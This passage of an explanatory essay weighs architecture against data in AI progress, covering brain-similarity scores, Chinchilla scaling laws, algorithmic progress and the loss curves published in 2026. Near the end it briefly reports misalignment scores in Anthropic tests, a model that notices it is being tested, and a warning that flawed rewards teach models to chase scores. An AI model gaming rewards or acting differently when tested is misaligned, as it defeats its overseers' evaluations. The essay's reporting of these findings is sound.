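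The scores may also be too coarse to detect many differences between networks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that networks with very different designs learn a shared set of patterns when they process natural images. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these patterns had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If so few patterns determine the score, two networks can score the same while differing in almost everything else they represent.

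### Resembling the brain and recognising objects

A network can resemble the visual cortex and still be poor at recognizing images. Leutenegger's untrained network classified 10.0 per cent of test pictures correctly, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories, while the trained one classified 75.0 per cent correctly. The Johns Hopkins researchers gave their best random network a trained final step that assigned scene labels, and it still did far worse than AlexNet, so never having learned the labels does not fully explain the poor performance. Its units did not carry the information needed to tell the scenes apart, at least not in a form that a simple classifier could use.

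Closer resemblance to the brain does not guarantee better object recognition in trained networks either. Gokce and colleagues gave a vision transformer further training on brain recordings alongside its usual task. Its brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Four other networks showed the same small trade-off. Across networks trained in the ordinary way, however, better classifiers tend to have higher brain scores, until the scores level off.

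None of these studies tested reasoning. They used still pictures, and most of the recordings came from visual areas of the brain. A network's score for predicting those responses is little evidence of how it would plan or solve a puzzle.

According to ScienceBlog, Bonner expects a brain-like starting design to speed up learning dramatically, and he contrasts AI companies' huge datasets with people, who "learn to see using very little data". That contrast depends on what counts as data. If a child takes in three views a second for 12 waking hours a day, it has had about 190 million views by age four. Meta's largest model reached half its final brain score after about 800 million images, only about four times as many, although a child's successive views are much more alike than separate photographs. Children do receive far fewer labels than most image classifiers.

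Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025) tested part of the idea in *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold*, using a convolutional network with fixed, hand-chosen filters. They showed it 100,000 unlabelled photographs, and each layer learned to keep only the directions along which its input varied most. The network then predicted fMRI responses about as well as a conventionally trained one, up to its middle layers. When they trained it further to classify pictures, it improved faster and reached higher accuracy than a copy with a random start. It also did well when they trained only the second half of its layers.

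This is good evidence that a better starting state speeds up later learning, but not that a better wiring plan does, because both copies had the same architecture and the head start came from 100,000 photographs. The random copy predicted the brain substantially worse, even with convolution and hand-chosen filters built in. Passi and colleagues also measured speed in passes through the training pictures, so a faster learner did not necessarily need fewer pictures.

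A direct test would start several architectures from random connection strengths, train each on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled pictures per category, and compare how accurately they name new pictures. If Bonner is right, the architectures with the highest brain scores before training will need the fewest pictures to reach a given accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf's 600 networks provide much of the material for this test, but their analysis concentrates on how data changes resemblance to the brain. The simulated chicks are a reason for caution about Bonner's view, because vision transformers learned to recognise objects from one chick's views without a built-in preference for local patches.

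## What scaling laws say about data and architecture

Researchers usually train one architecture at many sizes on many amounts of text, then fit a formula to the errors. The formula lets them estimate how much more data would reduce error as much as a better design would. They have never trained several kinds of language model across the full range of text amounts, from what a child encounters to what a company uses to train a model.

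### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers on 5 to 500 billion tokens and found that a simple sum predicted the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. If a text reads "I really like chocolate", the calculation uses the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after seeing "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token in a test text. If a model gave three tokens in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss would be 1.07. The loss is the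 natural logarithm of perplexity, so this model's perplexity is about 2.9 (e^1.07).

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are numbers that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 describe the error caused by the model being too small. A sets how large that error is, and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
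- B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 do the same for the error caused by too little text.

The last term shows what a shortage of text costs. A five-year-old from a talkative home has heard about 60 million words, or 120 million tokens at two tokens per word:

410.7 ÷ 120,000,000^0.28 ≈ 2.25

For the larger DeepSeek model's 33 trillion tokens, the same term is about 0.067. A transformer limited to the child's words would have a perplexity about 9.5 times worse than one with unlimited text, while the DeepSeek model's would be only 7 per cent worse. These figures are extrapolations, because both amounts of text lie outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

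### What a better design is worth in data

If a new architecture halved B and changed nothing else, the old one would need about 12 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)) to match it. Reducing B by just 10 per cent has the same effect as training on about 46 per cent more text. Because β is small, adding data brings only small gains in this formula, so a modest improvement in design can replace a great deal of text.

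In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues checked the original fit. They recovered the data points from the published charts and got different values: E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. They also found that the original margins of error were far too narrow, since margins that small would have required some 600,000 experiments. One of the DeepMind researchers later said the original fitting program had stopped too early.

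| | 2022 numbers | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Data term, child's 120 million tokens | 2.25 | 2.31 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| Data term, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| Extra data that halving B is worth | 12 times | 6.7 times |

Under the refitted scaling law, extra training text helps more, and a better architecture can substitute for less of it. The original and refitted versions give similar estimates for the child, but their estimates for the DeepSeek model differ almost threefold.

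The formula also shows how much better the brain's design would have to be if it alone explained children's sample efficiency. To get a data term as low as DeepSeek's from a child's words, a learner would need a B about 33 times smaller by the 2022 numbers, or about 98 times smaller by the refit. This overstates the requirement, because no five-year-old could predict web text as well as that model. The learner could also keep the original B if β were 0.47 instead of 0.28. Changing the exponent has a large effect when the gap in data is this big, so it is important to know whether architecture can change it.

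### What companies do now

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. They recommended increasing both in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and had used about as much training computation.

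That advice minimises the computation needed to train a model and ignores the computation needed to use it. By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with about 2.6 times as much text. Training it would take 30 per cent more computation, but each token it generated would take half as much. For a popular model, the saving in use matters far more than the extra training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models now get up to 100 times more training than the Chinchilla advice implies, partly because reinforcement learning also requires running the model many times.

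The old ratio is hard to apply to current designs such as the larger DeepSeek model. That model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. But it uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and the ratio is about 670 if only those are counted. The formula comes from models that used all their parameters for every token, so it doesn't determine which count is right. Both sets of fitted numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the general form, with a floor and two shrinking terms, is still a useful way to think about scaling.

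### One formula for each architecture

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the values of A, B, α and β to transformers trained on their text with their method. A network with different wiring, such as a sparse one, would need its own fit. More text reliably improves a transformer, but this doesn't show that text matters more than wiring, because they didn't vary the wiring.

A change in architecture could change the constant B or the exponent β, and it matters which. The table shows how much extra text a standard architecture with the 2022 numbers would need to match two imaginary rivals. The first rival has half the standard B. The second performs exactly as well as the standard at one billion tokens but has a β of 0.33.

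| Rival's training text | To match the halved B | To match the higher β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 12 times | none |
| 100 billion | 12 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 trillion | 12 times | 5.2 times |
| 1,000 trillion | 12 times | 12 times |

Improving the constant in a scaling law has the same effect as multiplying the data by the same factor at every scale. The benefit of a better exponent grows with scale, so a small experiment can fail to show it at all.

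Early evidence suggested that better architectures reduce error but don't change the rate at which it falls as training data grows. Hestness, Narang, Ardalani and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, found this pattern in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition.

Tay, Dehghani, Abnar and colleagues (2022) complicated this in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, which compared ten designs, including the transformer, several of its variants and convolutional networks. The best design at one scale was not always the best at another, so the curves crossed. A difference in the constant alone could not cause that. But the study varied model size and not the amount of text, so its results concern A and α more than B and β.

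The clearest evidence on data comes from physics, where researchers can build an exact law into a network. If you rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network is built so that its predictions always follow this rule. In *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks* (2022), Batzner, Musaelian, Sun and colleagues predicted forces between atoms more accurately than earlier models did, using up to a thousand times less data. As training data grew, the error of their equivariant networks also fell more steeply than that of a version without directional information.

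Brehmer, Behrends, de Haan and colleagues tested whether that lead lasts in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They trained transformers with and without built-in symmetry to predict how solid bodies move and collide. The symmetric transformers learned from less data, but the ordinary ones closed the gap when they trained for long enough on rotated copies of the examples. This resembles the puzzle-solving networks' use of rotated grids. But when both kinds had the same amount of computation, the symmetric transformers did better at every level tested.

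Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reached a stronger conclusion in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* (2025). They fitted separate curves for several networks that predict forces between atoms and found that the exponents depended on the architecture. Networks with built-in symmetry improved faster with data, size and computation, and those that represented directions in more detail improved faster still. The advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale, contrary to the common view that a large enough network can learn the symmetry.

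These findings support a version of the wiring claim. Building structure that matches the problem into a model can reduce the data it needs, sometimes by a factor that grows with the dataset. The findings don't transfer easily to reasoning, because nobody knows of a law of language as exact as the rotational symmetry of molecules. The structure also came from physicists, not from a brain.

For language, the best evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). It compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers and that carry forward only a running summary of the text. It found different scaling exponents for the two when each used its computation in the best way. Many other innovations made little difference to how performance scaled.

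This is a difference in wiring in the broad sense, since it concerns which earlier positions a unit can receive signals from. Judging by these experiments, changes that affect the exponent are rare, but one such change can outweigh many small improvements. The measured exponent was for computation, which combines size and data, so the experiment does not show how much less text a transformer needed.

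### Dividing up the progress

We can also ask how much of the past improvement in language models came from more computation, from data and from better algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computation it saves, so a new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but growth in computation contributed even more to the overall improvement.

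Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the algorithmic gains had come from. They started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain over the period, based on the work of Ho and colleagues. They then removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, for a total under 100-fold. Including gains that grow with scale raised the total to 6,930-fold, most of which came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

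By this accounting, a change of architecture produced the largest single algorithmic gain of the decade. The gain was far smaller for small models, so a study confined to them would have missed most of it.

Patel and Han looked at a later period and got almost the opposite result. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction was 44-fold, and about two-thirds of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from better text.

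The two results are compatible because Patel and Han's earliest recipe, GPT-2, is already a transformer, so their period begins after the switch that Gundlach and colleagues found to matter most. Everything Patel and Han count under "model" refines that basic design, and some of it, such as changes to the optimiser and the starting values, has nothing to do with wiring.

"Data" also has an unusual meaning here, the quality of the text rather than the amount a model reads. All the models in a comparison used the same amount of computation, so the 12-fold gain measures only the benefit of better text. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections are much larger, and their makers train programs to predict which pages will improve a model.

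The largest experiment also used only 10¹⁹ operations. The larger DeepSeek model needed about 10²⁵, a million times as many, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters more for small models, which have little room for useless text. They also think better architectures were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and their measure doesn't capture that benefit.

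In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to explain why such accounts disagree so easily. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Based on its 2025 curve, the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. Now suppose the company trains a model with the new methods but only 10²⁵ operations, and the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it. The new methods then look only 2.5 times as efficient. Both figures are correct, but part of the first gain exists only because the company also used more computation.

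So there is no single correct way to divide progress among computation, data and algorithms. A new architecture can help little until there is enough computation and text to use it, and an old architecture may gain little from the extra text. However, Patel and Han found that their two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding the effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. That may hold only at the small scale they tested.

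### The sudden drop in 2026

Companies rarely publish the loss of their models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most methods in AI use the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of text. He therefore proposed loss as a shared measure of progress, which companies could use to agree on safety limits.

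OpenAI measured 13 models on the same test text from its own program code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Losses are comparable only on the same text, and these are all below Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69 because program code is more predictable than ordinary text and companies split text into tokens differently.

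METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR estimates that the rate increased by a factor of about 4 to 10.

A scaling law for one fixed architecture predicts that progress slows when the amount of training text grows at a steady rate. Suppose a company's data term is 0.30 and the company uses four times as much text each year. With a β of 0.28, the term falls by 0.097 in the first year, 0.065 in the second and 0.044 in the third. The term shrinks by the same proportion every year, so each drop is smaller than the last. To speed up, the company has to increase its computation and text much faster than before, or change the curve with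 a better architecture, better text or a better training method.

We can't tell from the published losses which of these happened. The most mundane explanation is that several years' improvements arrived together. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and started to fall with GPT-5.3. A LessWrong user argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this fits what was already public. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power it had not been able to exploit. On this account, the loss fell steeply partly because it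 had stayed flat for so long. The user doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that any more dramatic explanation has to fit the evidence better.

Some of the drop could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Newer models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which would improve their predictions of code more than of other text. Ivanov tested this last possibility in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring the loss of 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The scores agreed closely, so the use of code probably matters little, at least for open models.

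A second company's figures make a pure artefact less likely. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic uses its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the values.

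| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. This 2026 speedup was much smaller than OpenAI's, which fits the idea that OpenAI was also catching up after a long delay. Both rates are uncertain because each is based on only two models, and the later rate depends heavily on the unreleased model.

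Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan's explanation, as 机器之心 reports it, is that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in ability, so a model's loss is now a better guide to its ability than its total training computation. That counts against the simplest version of the scale argument, in which models improve mainly because companies use more computation to train each one. It is not specific evidence for wiring, because "algorithms" here can include better text, better optimisers and synthetic data. Kaplan adds that companies still need enormous computing power for experiments.

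Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation in place of dates. If newer models had lower losses for the same computation, size and spending could not be the whole explanation. Separating the effects of architecture and data would also require training the old architecture on the new text and the new architecture on the old text, which only the companies can do.

### What loss leaves out

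Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it to set a limit on AI development. His first objection, the most relevant here, is that pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which has produced much recent progress.

The clearest cases are models with almost the same loss but very different abilities. The index in this table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

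| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

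Ivanov estimated how much models improve at a fixed loss, using 19 open models that reason before they answer. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability index from its loss and release date. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52 per cent) did not depend on predicting text better.

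The margin of error on that share runs from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov says the share may not apply to the leading companies. Even so, it limits what scaling laws can show about the two claims, because the Chinchilla formula and its successors describe only the ability a model gains from learning to predict text. If roughly half the recent gains came after that stage of training, better architecture and more text together account for at most the other half.

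Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training adjustments shrink at the end of pretraining, or give the model goals besides prediction, without harming the finished product. Nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss, so they would lose almost nothing by doing this. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on any text that contains one but could be extremely capable.

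The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. In Anthropic's tests of four models from the same generation, the larger ones misbehaved less, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the best at noticing that it was being tested.

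### How much more text there is

The case for data depends on companies being able to keep finding more of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text (range 100 to 1,000 trillion), and that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

By that estimate, the larger DeepSeek model learned from about a ninth of the world's usable public text. Training on the rest as well would reduce its data term from 0.067 to 0.036 under the 2022 numbers, or from 0.024 to 0.011 under the refit. An architecture that halved B would reduce the term slightly more than the remaining text would under the 2022 numbers, and slightly less under the refit. The limited supply of text therefore makes a better design more valuable, although neither version of the formula has been tested at this scale.

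Companies can also train models on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes through a text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. The networks that Raviv and colleagues trained on household speech relied on far more repetition, though they were much smaller and had a simpler task.

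Careful data selection is another substitute for quantity, and it can change the shape of the scaling curve. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed in theory that a learner given only the most useful examples can improve faster than a power law allows, then observed this in networks trained on image datasets. The scaling exponent therefore depends on how well the data is chosen as well as on the architecture.

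But stricter filtering leaves less text, so models must train on it more times. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over excellent text work less well than one pass over a larger and more mixed collection. They compare the small models of 2019 to sailboats that could carry only the most valuable cargo, and today's to container ships that can carry anything remotely useful. If recent progress has come from training on more text, it will stall when the text runs out, unless synthetic text written by models can replace it. Companies already use synthetic text widely. Patel and Han did not test how well it works, but have no particular reason to think it will fail.

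Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage by producing its own data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This needs no new text from people, but it needs tasks whose answers a program can check. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, and Kaplan warns that a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores or behave badly.

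Reinforcement learning also has scaling laws, which look different from Chinchilla's. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as training compute increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Some training choices changed how fast a model reached its ceiling, and others raised the ceiling. Like Chinchilla's, these experiments varied the training and kept the basic wiring the same.
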